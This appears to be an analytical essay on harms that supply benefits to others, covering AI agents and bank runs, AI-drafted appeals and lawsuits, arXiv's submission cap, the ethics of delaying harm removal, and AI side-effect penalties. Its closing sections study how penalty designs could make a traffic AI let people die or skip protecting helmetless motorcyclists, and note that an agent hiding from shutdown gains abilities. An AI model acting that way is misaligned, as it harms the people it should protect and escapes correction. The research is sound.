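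A larger danger is that many savers could leave a bank at once. Banks make loans lasting years with deposits that customers can withdraw today, which works because most customers leave their money in place. Researchers have started to test whether AI agents would all withdraw together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment in which each participant received private information and could also see what others had done. Language models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment. When researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when it was profitable, but they still passed up most of those opportunities.

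*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven language models in simulated bank runs and two other settings where each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Failures occurred across the models, and changes to the rules of the simulation helped some models much more than others. The experiments did not involve real savers. Household assistants might also move savings at the same time without copying one another, because thousands of them responded to the same interest rate on the same morning.

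Central banks have so far paid more attention to banks' use of AI agents than to households' use of them. *Money Talks*, a Bank of Canada working paper (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), found that a general-purpose agent could manage the cash a bank needs for its daily payments much as a prudent human would. If household agents made deposits less predictable, banks would need to hold more of that cash and could lend less.

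### Hassle as a way to ration aid

Some services stay within their budgets because applying for them is tiresome. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a tiresome application process can be useful when a government can't tell who needs its help. If a programme shares $10,000 equally among 100 applicants, half of them needy and half comfortable, each person gets $100.

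Now the programme makes applicants queue for four hours. The 50 comfortable people earn $60 an hour and would each lose $240 by queuing, so they all stay at home and each needy person gets $200. If a needy person's time is worth $10 an hour, the queue costs them $40 and leaves them with $160, $60 more than they would have had without the queue.

The argument assumes that hassle is less of a burden for needy people than for others. That is plausible for waiting in a queue, but much less so for understanding a form or collecting documents while ill. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied American disability benefits after the government closed some of the offices that helped people apply. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closures therefore deterred a larger share of the people who would have qualified than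 of those who would not, and the effect was especially large among people with little education.

Hassle sometimes does sort people as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food aid but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those whom nobody contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter saying they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help applying. The extra people who enrolled were less needy, on average, than those who enrolled unprompted. But they were also entitled to the aid, and in the group offered help there were about twice as many of them as people who would have enrolled anyway.

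AI can explain a form and fill in most of it, but it can't stand in a queue. So it will mainly remove the obstacles that keep out ill or less educated people, and leave those that deter people with well-paid jobs. Those who gain will mostly be the people the programme is meant to help. But unless the government increases the budget, existing recipients will get less, or officials will have to ration the money in some other way.

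### Denied insurance claims

Patients rarely challenge an insurer's refusal to pay. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), a report by the health policy research group KFF. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in a thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, and patients took only 4% of the upheld denials to an independent reviewer. In a 2023 survey, 51% of insured adults were not sure whether they had a right to such a review.

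Insurers reverse about a third of the denials that patients contest. That doesn't mean a third of the 85 million claims they denied were wrongly refused, since people presumably appeal when they have a strong case or a lot of money at stake. Many of the other denials involved duplicate claims, missing information or services the plan didn't cover. Still, if patients appealed one denial in ten, insurers would face 8.5 million appeals, about 32 times as many as in 2024.

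Much of the money that patients fail to claim probably goes to other policyholders. Federal law requires these insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or refund the difference, so they can't keep all the savings as profit. When patients give up on denied claims, they help keep premiums down for people who never had a claim denied. If AI made appeals routine, patients with valid claims would gain and premiums would rise a little for everyone.

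Patients can already use Fight Health Insurance, a free AI tool that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, to draft an appeal from a denial letter. The 2024 figures are too early to show much effect from such tools.

The evidence is better for complaints to financial companies. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 people were using AI for about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin found that complaints written with AI were more likely to obtain compensation or other relief. This may be because clear writing helps a company understand what went wrong. But if companies instead took a well-written letter as a sign that the customer would not give up, the advantage will shrink once every letter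 is well written.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Anyone in the United States can bring a federal lawsuit without a lawyer, which courts call filing *pro se*. Few people used to do it, because writing a complaint that satisfies the federal rules is difficult. For about twenty years, these cases made up a steady 11% of federal civil lawsuits, excluding those brought by prisoners. The table shows what has changed, using figures from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026).

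| Cases with a self-represented party | Before AI chatbots | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Share of civil cases | 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Cases resolved within 180 days: dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Cases resolved within 180 days: settled | 20% | 23% |
| Cases resolved within 180 days: self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

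A docket entry is any item on the court's record of a case, such as a motion or an order. The average court's total number of docket entries in self-represented cases rose by 158%, because there were more cases and more entries in each. The increase has continued, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts another 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May.

Everybody got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to prove that AI caused the rise, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The increase came in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is producing a document, and hardly appeared in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

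Some of the new plaintiffs have benefited. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, though the court data don't show what the settlements were worth. Outright victories remain so rare that Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting more access to justice.

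Complaints written with AI may be weaker than others. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints flagged for signs of AI with the rest. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints were also more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't account for the surge in complaints.

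This finding is compatible with the nearly stable outcomes in the table. About 14% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson examined showed signs of AI beyond the rate expected from older documents. If the same share of all self-represented cases showed signs of AI, and the dismissal rate for those cases were 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

Defendants bear much of the cost, since they usually have to pay a lawyer to answer even a hopeless complaint. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by an employers' law firm, which found that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025. Other people with cases in the same courts could also be worse off if judges fall behind, but so far that has not happened. Self-represented cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic, so judges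 and their staff seem to be absorbing the extra work.

They may not be able to do so for long. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and interim guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. The filing fee is already $405, and courts waive it for people who can't afford it, so a higher fee would mostly deter people with modest incomes.

Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes more than a dozen employment cases in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs whose AI-written briefs cited false or misstated precedents.

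Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that other judges want courts to change how they manage cases to avoid restricting access. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. A barrier against false citations seems easy to defend, because it affects only people who fail to check their work, but a general limit on filings would also stop people with good claims who had little chance of being heard before.

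### Two papers a month

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions because AI had helped raise them to five times the usual number. A magazine with enough money can hire more editors. arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before journals review them, relies on volunteer moderators to reject unsuitable work and doesn't charge authors.

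The time it took to write a paper used to protect those moderators from too many submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new policy, Boboris (2026) explains that there was once a "practical limit" on how many papers a person could produce, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went well beyond it. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

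AI had made papers easier to write but not much easier to moderate. arXiv tried several narrower restrictions before it limited everyone (Gault, 2026). In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. From January 2026 new authors needed an endorsement from an established author, and an academic email address was no longer enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. Since October 1, it has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. arXiv calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

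The limit should help authors whose papers were waiting behind other people's. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, which could delay good ones for days or weeks. The limit hurts productive researchers who have more than two good papers ready in a month, and even rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have.

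The old filter wasn't very fair either. It measured how much effort an author could put into writing, so it favoured fluent English speakers and people with spare time over those who only had a good result. But it discouraged people from submitting work they didn't think was worth writing up. A monthly limit doesn't do that, because an author can still submit two poor papers.

Researchers can also get round the limit because it applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement. In October arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, compared with average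 growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the increase a little, but one month is too short to tell.

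## Whether a lost benefit is a reason to keep a harm

arXiv now restricts submissions by rule because the labour of writing a paper no longer does. Someone could defend slowing down the removal of a harm in a similar way, to protect the people who depend on it. The argument for delay has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm supplies a benefit to somebody.
2. Removing the harm will remove the benefit.
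3. Losing the benefit matters morally.
4. So there is a reason to slow or limit the removal of the harm.

Hardly anyone argues that road deaths should continue because they supply organs for transplant. But British vaccine advisers accepted a version of this argument about chickenpox for more than a decade. They advised against vaccinating all children partly because exposure to infected children was thought to boost adults' immunity to shingles.

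Premise 1 is a factual claim, and it holds for organs, fines and billing work. People can still be badly wrong about the size of the benefit, as the chickenpox advisers were. Premise 2 holds only if nobody replaces the benefit, so it is weaker for fines than for donor hearts, which are harder to replace than revenue.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on who loses what. A patient who dies for lack of a liver suffers a serious loss, and nobody gains a matching amount. Fines only transfer money, so losing fine revenue matters to a town's residents but leaves society no poorer.

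The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose a doctor can cure a patient who pays a live-in carer. The carer will lose their job, and that loss matters morally. It gives people a reason to warn the carer early and perhaps help them find other work, but it would be bizarre to treat the patient more slowly to protect the job. The argument also needs the premise that delay is an acceptable way to respond to the loss.

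### Three views of the loss

On the *full-count view*, every consequence matters, however it comes about, so the patient waiting for a liver matters as much as the driver in the crash. If automated vehicles could prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying them by one month would allow about 833 deaths and supply about 121 organs. On this view, the organs are a reason for delay, but the deaths far outweigh them.

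That answer depends, however, on how many lives each death saves. A helmetless motorcyclist's death saves at most about 0.33 lives through transplants. If better medicine raised this to three, the full-count view would favour leaving some motorcyclists unprotected, unless patients could get organs in a less harmful way.

The *exclusion view* gives no weight to a benefit that comes from injuring people who did not agree to the injury, at least as a reason to let the injuries continue. It still allows surgeons to use the organs of people who die. The view is most convincing for someone like a pedestrian, who did not agree to the risk. It is harder to apply to a motorcyclist who chose to ride without a helmet, or a bank customer who agreed to the overdraft terms without reading them. It is also less convincing when the stakes are very unequal. If mild rashes in ten children somehow prevented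 one adult's death, the view would give that death no weight in the decision whether to prevent the rashes.

On the *remedy view*, the loss is a reason to find a substitute or help the people who lose, but never a reason to keep the harm. This works well for fines, since a tax can replace the revenue. It offers much less to a heart patient who will die before anyone develops a substitute. Its defenders also have to explain why a loss could justify spending millions on new sources of organs but not delaying the harm's removal by a single day. Their best answer is that taxpayers share the cost of a substitute, whereas the harm from delay falls entirely on the people who die or are injured in the meantime, who owe transplant patients no more than anyone else does.

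### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagined a society that kills people for their organs as fairly as possible. Transplants always work, so one healthy person could save two patients, one who needs a heart and one who needs lungs. When doctors have two or more patients to save and no organs from natural deaths, a computer picks a donor at random, and the doctors kill that person. Since each death saves at least two people, everyone might have a better chance of a long life.

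Harris let Y and Z answer the obvious objections. People might live in terror of being chosen, but the risk could be lower than that of dying on the roads, which terrifies few people. Killing may seem worse than letting die, but Y and Z argue that doctors who refuse to save them are killing them too. Peter Singer argued in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977) that dying because of a kidney disease is as unfair as dying because of a lottery number. Harris thought the most promising objection was that people have a right to defend themselves, though Y and Z claim the same right. He suspected that only moral intuition could answer them, and said that utilitarians ought to support the scheme.

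A utilitarian can object to the lottery by pointing to dangers Harris acknowledged, such as someone tampering with the computer. But that objection depends on how well people run the lottery, and most people object to it for other reasons.

The lottery saves at least two lives for each person killed, about six times the upper estimate for the death of a helmetless motorcyclist. The numerical argument for keeping roads dangerous to supply organs is therefore even stronger when applied to the lottery. Anyone who rejects the lottery must have a reason other than the number of lives saved, and that reason may also count against keeping roads dangerous.

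The lottery kills people, while delaying a safety system only lets them die, which may make delay less bad. But a delay meant to preserve the organ supply, like the lottery, achieves its purpose only if people die. A delay for further testing would achieve its purpose even if nobody crashed in the meantime.

Y and Z say that they do not intend the donor's death, that they want only the organs, and that they would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. This is hard to accept as a defence of killing someone, but it supports the remedy view, because even the people with the most to gain from the lottery would prefer a substitute.

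### Early deaths as savings

In 2000 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to calculate how smoking affected Czech public finances. The resulting study, *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), estimated that the state had gained 5,815 million koruna in 1999, or about $146 million. The state collected 20,270 million in taxes and duties and saved 1,193 million on health care, pensions and housing because smokers died early. But smoking also cost it 15,647 million, mostly for medical treatment.

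The Wall Street Journal reported the findings in July 2001. Eva Kralikova, a Czech public health leader quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said that by this logic the government should kill everyone on the day they retired. HispanicAd's *Anti-Tobacco Coalition Steps Up Ad Campaign Criticizing Philip Morris* describes an anti-smoking group's newspaper advertisements, which showed a corpse with a price tag of $1,227 on its toe, the amount the state supposedly saved per dead smoker. The reaction was strongest in the United States. Carey's *Philip Morris apologises for controversial report on smoking* reports little reaction in the Czech Republic.

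Philip Morris apologised later that month for "a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values" (Los Angeles Times, *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*). The company also cancelled similar studies in four other countries. CBS News reported that the company, which profited from smoking, had used the study to lobby the Czech government against stricter rules on cigarettes.

The consultants had been more careful than the coverage suggested. They would still have found a net gain without the savings from early deaths. They left out smokers' private costs and said that nobody should use the study to judge whether smoking was good or bad for society. But the financial result may have been wrong. A later *Critique of the Philip Morris study of the cost of smoking* found that correcting one error turned the gain into a loss of at least $373 million a year.

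On the full-count view, the study's main fault was leaving out the harm to smokers. It assumed 22,000 smoking deaths in 1999, and the state saved about 54,000 koruna per death, less than ten months of an average pension. Smokers lost 5.23 years of life on average, so the savings would outweigh that loss only if a year of life were worth less than about $260. Much of the money was also a transfer, because the state kept pensions that smokers would otherwise have received.

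This doesn't fully explain the outrage. Taxes made up 94% of the gains in the study, yet the critics focused on the other 6%. Many people accept that governments earn money from smoking but find it offensive to list deaths as income. The exclusion view explains that reaction better, although smokers did in some sense choose to smoke, and addiction makes it hard to say how freely they chose.

In its apology, Philip Morris also said that "no one benefits" from the diseases smoking causes, but by its own study's figures, the pension system did benefit. The company could have admitted the saving and still denied that it was any reason to tolerate smoking. On the remedy view, if people live longer and pensions cost more, the government has a reason to raise contributions or change the retirement age.

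### Chickenpox and shingles

The virus that causes chickenpox stays dormant in the nerves after a child recovers. Decades later it can reactivate as shingles, a painful rash that is usually worse than chickenpox. In 1965 the British doctor Edgar Hope-Simpson suggested that contact with infected children boosts adults' immunity, which keeps the virus dormant. Researchers call this the *exogenous boosting hypothesis*. If it is correct, children's illness protects adults, and a vaccine that ended chickenpox would lead to more shingles.

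In *Exposure to varicella boosts immunity to herpes-zoster* (2002), Brisson, Gay and colleagues estimated that the boost lasted 20 years on average. They expected mass chickenpox vaccination to cause a "major epidemic" of shingles that would affect more than half of the people who were aged 10 to 44 when vaccination began.

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the UK government, considered the question in 2009. Its *Statement on varicella and herpes zoster vaccines* cited models in which shingles rose for 40 to 60 years and vaccinating children against chickenpox became cost-effective only after 80 to 100 years or more. A shingles vaccine for older people would offset only part of the increase, because most of the extra cases would be in middle-aged adults too young to receive it. The committee advised against vaccinating children and recommended a shingles vaccine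 for people in their seventies. Some other countries also postponed chickenpox vaccination at least partly because of the predicted rise in shingles, according to *Herpes Zoster Risk Reduction through Exposure to Chickenpox Patients* (Ogunjimi, Van Damme and Beutels, 2013).

The United States had been vaccinating children against chickenpox since 1995, so its records could be used to test the prediction. *The Impact of Universal Varicella Vaccination on Herpes Zoster Incidence* (Leung, Dooling et al., 2022) examined insurance claims from 1998 to 2019. Shingles among adults over 30 increased at first and then declined, starting with the oldest. According to a review, *Impact of varicella vaccination on the epidemiology of herpes zoster*, the increase had begun before vaccination and did not speed up afterwards, and shingles was also becoming more common in countries that did not vaccinate.

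Boosting seems to be real, however. Forbes, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, studied 9,604 British adults who had had shingles and had lived with a child with chickenpox. They compared each adult's risk after the child's illness with the same person's risk at other times, so lasting differences between people could not distort the result. The adults were 33% less likely to develop shingles in the first two years after exposure, and still 27% less likely after 10 to 20 years.

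The older models assumed complete protection for up to 20 years. Protection of about 30% over the same period prevents less than a third as many cases of shingles. Living with a sick child also involves much heavier exposure than meeting one on a bus, so the effect across the population is probably weaker still. In the terms used for organ donation, the dependency existed but the models overestimated its yield.

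JCVI's 2023 statement reversed the advice. The committee now thought a boost lasted about 3 years, and under a new model, vaccinating children would be cost-effective and might save money. Since 1 January 2026, children have received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox at 12 and 18 months, as UKHSA's *What is the MMRV vaccine and is my child eligible?* (2025) explains. A catch-up dose for children born between January 2020 and August 2022 began in November, according to East Sussex County Council's *Chickenpox vaccine added to routine childhood immunisations from January 2026*.

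The delay did substantial harm. In 2025, the last year before the vaccination programme, hospitals in England admitted 3,037 children and teenagers with chickenpox, and GPs saw about 15,000 (Wilkinson, *Over 3,000 children hospitalised with chickenpox in England in 2025*, 2026). Vaccination in the United States reduced such admissions by up to 88%, and a reduction of that size would have meant about 2,700 fewer in England that year. Families could already buy the vaccine privately for about £150 (IBTimes UK, *Free Chickenpox Jabs Start Across UK as NHS Adds Vaccine*, 2026), so the delay mostly affected children whose parents could not or did not pay.

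Philosophers disagreed about vaccinating children against chickenpox while the science was still unsettled. In *Varicella-zoster virus vaccination under the exogenous boosting hypothesis*, Luyten, Ogunjimi and Beutels (2014) thought that a utilitarian had grounds to oppose it, because several models predicted more ill health in total. But they came out in favor of vaccination by asking which principles everyone could reasonably accept. Adults could get a shingles vaccine, which halved the number of cases in people over 60. The benefit to children also deserved more weight because it was nearly certain, while the harm to adults was a forecast.

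Malm and Navin went further in *Pox Parties for Grannies?* (2020). They argued that discouraging vaccination to prevent other people's shingles would be wrong even if the hypothesis were true, because it harms children and treats them merely as means. Critics objected that the same principle might forbid COVID-19 lockdowns, which burdened children largely to protect older people. Malm and Navin denied this in their reply, *Harming Children to Benefit Others* (2020).

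The old policy left children worse off than vaccination would have, even if a defender could call it a fair exchange between generations, in which people catch chickenpox as children and get immune boosts from other people's children later. Vaccinated children rarely carry the ordinary virus, and Leung and colleagues found that shingles declined among young people born after vaccination began.

The exclusion view would have supported vaccination in 2009, which now looks right. But it would have supported vaccination even if the forecast had been accurate and half of a generation had developed shingles, which is much harder to accept. The remedy view would also have been hard to apply, since the shingles vaccine then available was not meant for most of the adults at risk. A better one is now available, and the UK is extending it to everyone from the age of 60.

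Under the full-count view, the recommendation depended on the current model's results. JCVI promised to review its advice and did, but the evidence that changed its mind came largely from a country that had already begun vaccinating. If every government had waited for proof that shingles would not increase, nobody could have obtained that proof. A trial in one region, with careful monitoring of adults, might have settled the question sooner.

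### What people who relied on the harm are owed

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock explained why ending a bad policy often hurts people who never profited from it. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence earns its owner an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a 5% return, the licence will sell for $200,000. The first owner, who got it free, gains $200,000 by selling it. The buyer earns only an ordinary return, but loses the $200,000 if the city lifts the limit. Tullock's main advice was to avoid creating such privileges.

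Something similar may happen in towns that depend on fines for revenue. Henderson, Louisiana, collects very little property tax, so houses there may sell for more than they otherwise would. If fines fell and taxes rose, a family that bought last year would lose money, while the previous owner would keep the higher price. Collision repair is different because anyone can open a shop, and that competition keeps down the price of existing ones. An owner who leaves the trade mainly loses the value of equipment and skills that have few other uses.

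Governments sometimes get a reform through by compensating the people who would lose from it. From the 1930s the United States set quotas on how much tobacco farmers could grow, and the quotas became valuable property. In 2004 Congress abolished these quotas and paid about $10 billion over ten years to quota owners and growers, using a levy on tobacco companies. The payments made reform easier, but they went partly to people who had inherited a quota and rented it out.

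American law also gives some protection to people who have planned their lives around a policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said a federal agency must give a more detailed justification for changing a policy that people have seriously relied on. In 2020 the court blocked the government from ending DACA, a programme that gave people brought to the country as children protection from deportation. Officials had not considered that recipients had started degrees, careers and families because of it. The court said officials could still decide that other concerns mattered more, or give people more time to adjust.

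An agency must therefore consider reliance, but once it has done so, it may go ahead. A longer transition delays the removal of the harm, and it is easiest to justify when few people suffer in the meantime. A slow phase-out of dangerous cars would protect repair shops while the cars continued to injure people.

The legal duty to consider reliance applies to agencies that change their own policies. A company that builds a safer car has not changed an agency's policy, and no agency promised transplant patients organs from crash victims. A licensed business might therefore have a better reliance claim in court than a dying patient, although the patient's moral claim is much stronger.

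The moral claim of patients waiting for organs rests on need. They did not choose to depend on crashes and cannot protect themselves by investing elsewhere, and money usually cannot replace the heart they need. No one could identify which patients would have received organs from the crashes that safer roads prevented, so paying individuals for the loss is impractical. Patients need a larger supply of organs for everyone on the waiting list, and they would have the same claim if the shortage had some other cause.

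A company that charges hospitals to appeal denied claims profits from errors that lead to denials. Its investors accepted a risk and earned a return while the errors lasted. If AI prevents the errors, the company loses fees that hospitals no longer have any reason to pay. Compensating it would make somebody keep paying for mistakes that have stopped, and would encourage other investors to buy businesses that depend on errors because they would expect the same protection. A company that helped cause the errors would have even less reason to be compensated.

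A claims specialist at the company may have spent fifteen years learning insurers' rules, and cannot spread that effort across twenty companies the way an investor can spread money. Retraining and temporary income support would help the specialist without preserving the billing errors or rescuing the company.

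## Whether an AI system's objective should include these dependencies

When a government compensates a displaced claims specialist, it weighs the loss itself. Designers could instead have the AI system that removes the harm weigh some of these losses, by adding organ supply or town revenue to its *objective*, the quantity it tries to maximise. Since 2016, researchers have looked for ways to stop AI systems from damaging things their objectives leave out. Their methods work best when the damage is incidental to the task, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. A dependency is harder to handle because removing the harm also reduces the benefit that depends on it.

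### The assumption that disruption is bad

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective doesn't include the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking it, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. An objective that covers only one task gives no weight to anything else, so a system may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain.

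Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be "negative on average". People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. If that is right, designers can discourage change in general without listing everything that matters.

Dependencies weaken this assumption because the status quo that supplies the organs also includes the road deaths. Nobody arranged it on purpose, and a road safety system is meant to disrupt it. The loss of donors follows directly from the system's success, so it is not a random change either.

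A robot delivering a box can avoid a vase by walking around it, but a traffic system can't prevent a death without losing the organs that the death would have supplied. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) call side effects of the second kind unavoidable and point out that they force a trade-off between completing the task and avoiding the side effect.

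Amodei and colleagues recognized that they were using change as a proxy for harm to other people's interests. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." But people disagree about many side effects. Safer roads benefit drivers but leave fewer donor organs for patients on the transplant waiting list. We can't decide whose interests should prevail by measuring how much the world has changed.

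### How side-effect penalties work

Most proposals have the same general form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as follows:

Total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. The *baseline* is the state the system compares the world with, d measures how much the two differ, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty.

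The simplest version measures how much has changed from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because it would also make the system resist changes from nature or other people.

*Relative reachability* counts lost options instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

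where R(x, s) measures how easily the agent, meaning the AI system, can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. If half of all possible states contain an intact vase, breaking the vase puts that half out of reach, and d is 0.5. An earlier measure asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

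A traffic system could restore the number of organ donors at any time by no longer protecting people, so the simplest version of relative reachability would treat the fall in donors as reversible. It might not penalise the fall at all, even though patients who die waiting for an organ can't be brought back.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of extra goals. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the most reward it could go on to earn for that goal after taking action a. Then:

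Penalty = sum over goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(doing nothing) values. Suppose two goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes these values to 4 and 12. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.5 × 8 ÷ 20 = 0.2 points for the action.

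The extra goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that hides from the people trying to switch it off gains abilities by doing so. But a traffic system's extra goals might include keeping as many people alive as possible. Preventing crashes makes that goal easier to achieve, so the formula would penalize the system for saving lives.

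Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to do other jobs later:

Bonus = β × D × sum over tasks of F(i) × V(i)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. V(i) is higher the faster the agent could complete task i from the current state, and zero if it never could. β sets how much future tasks matter, and D gives the final state more weight than earlier ones.

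This bonus alone would give an agent a reason to take food away from someone about to eat it, since a future task might require the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it.

When something depends on a harm, the bonus includes what is lost by preventing the harm but not what is gained. If the system saves someone from the crash, a future task that needs that person's help adds nothing to the bonus, because the task is impossible in the reference world, where the person died. A task that needs the person's heart for a transplant is possible only in the reference world, so saving the person reduces the bonus. The value of the person's life is included only in the task reward.

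### Three baselines for organ supply

The choice of baseline determines which changes in donor numbers count against the system.

| Baseline | Donor supply in the comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Supply when the system was launched | Counts changes that other people caused |
| Inaction | Supply if the system had never acted | Can reward the system for undoing its own work |
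| Stepwise inaction | Supply if the system had skipped only its latest action | Gives no reward for repairing earlier losses |

Suppose a traffic system with a starting-state baseline had begun work at the end of 2024. It would have been penalized for the loss of 444 donors in 2025, which experts mostly blamed on public mistrust. At 0.044 donors per road death, it could have offset that loss by allowing about 10,000 more people to die on the roads.

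Krakovna and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two newer measures, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have changed the world permanently.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, since public trust would have fallen with or without the traffic system. But nobody can observe how many donors there would have been without the system. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of its small world in their 2018 experiments, but for real organ supply, even experts can't say whether other donors replaced none of the lost overdose donors or two thirds of them.

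With the stepwise baseline, the system compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This suits a robot that can safely stand still, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving system does nothing. The baseline would then include a crash and perhaps an organ donor, so ordinary steering would count as reducing the supply of organs.

Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline rests on a different assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes the world was well arranged at the start. The inaction baseline assumes the processes already under way were good, and the stepwise baseline allows for people adjusting to what the agent does. For organ donation, the third is the most realistic, because hospitals have already adapted by using older donors and more donors after circulatory death. None of the three distinguishes a process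 people value, such as transplantation, from the crashes that supply it.

### A traffic system with a donor penalty

Suppose designers give a system that controls traffic signals and speed warnings 1 point for each death it avoids. They subtract λ points for each donor by which the supply differs from the inaction baseline. Each road death supplies 0.044 donors on average, and nobody replaces the lost ones. If the system avoids N deaths, then:

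Score = N − λ × 0.044 × N = N × (1 − 0.044λ)

The score is zero when λ = 1 ÷ 0.044, or about 22.7. With λ = 10, preventing 10,000 deaths scores 10,000 − 4,400 = 5,600 points. With λ = 30, it scores 10,000 − 13,200 = −3,200 points, so the system does better by preventing no deaths. N cancels out, as in the earlier break-even formula, so the system prevents every death it can if λ is below about 22.7 and none if λ is above it.

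The result is worse if the system can choose whom to protect. At 2007 rates, 12.4% of helmetless motorcyclists killed on the road become organ donors, compared with 3.5% of everyone else killed on the road. With λ = 10, preventing a helmetless motorcyclist's death scores 1 − 1.24 = −0.24 points, and preventing any other road death scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The system would get its highest score by protecting everyone except helmetless motorcyclists, even though nobody told it to treat them differently.

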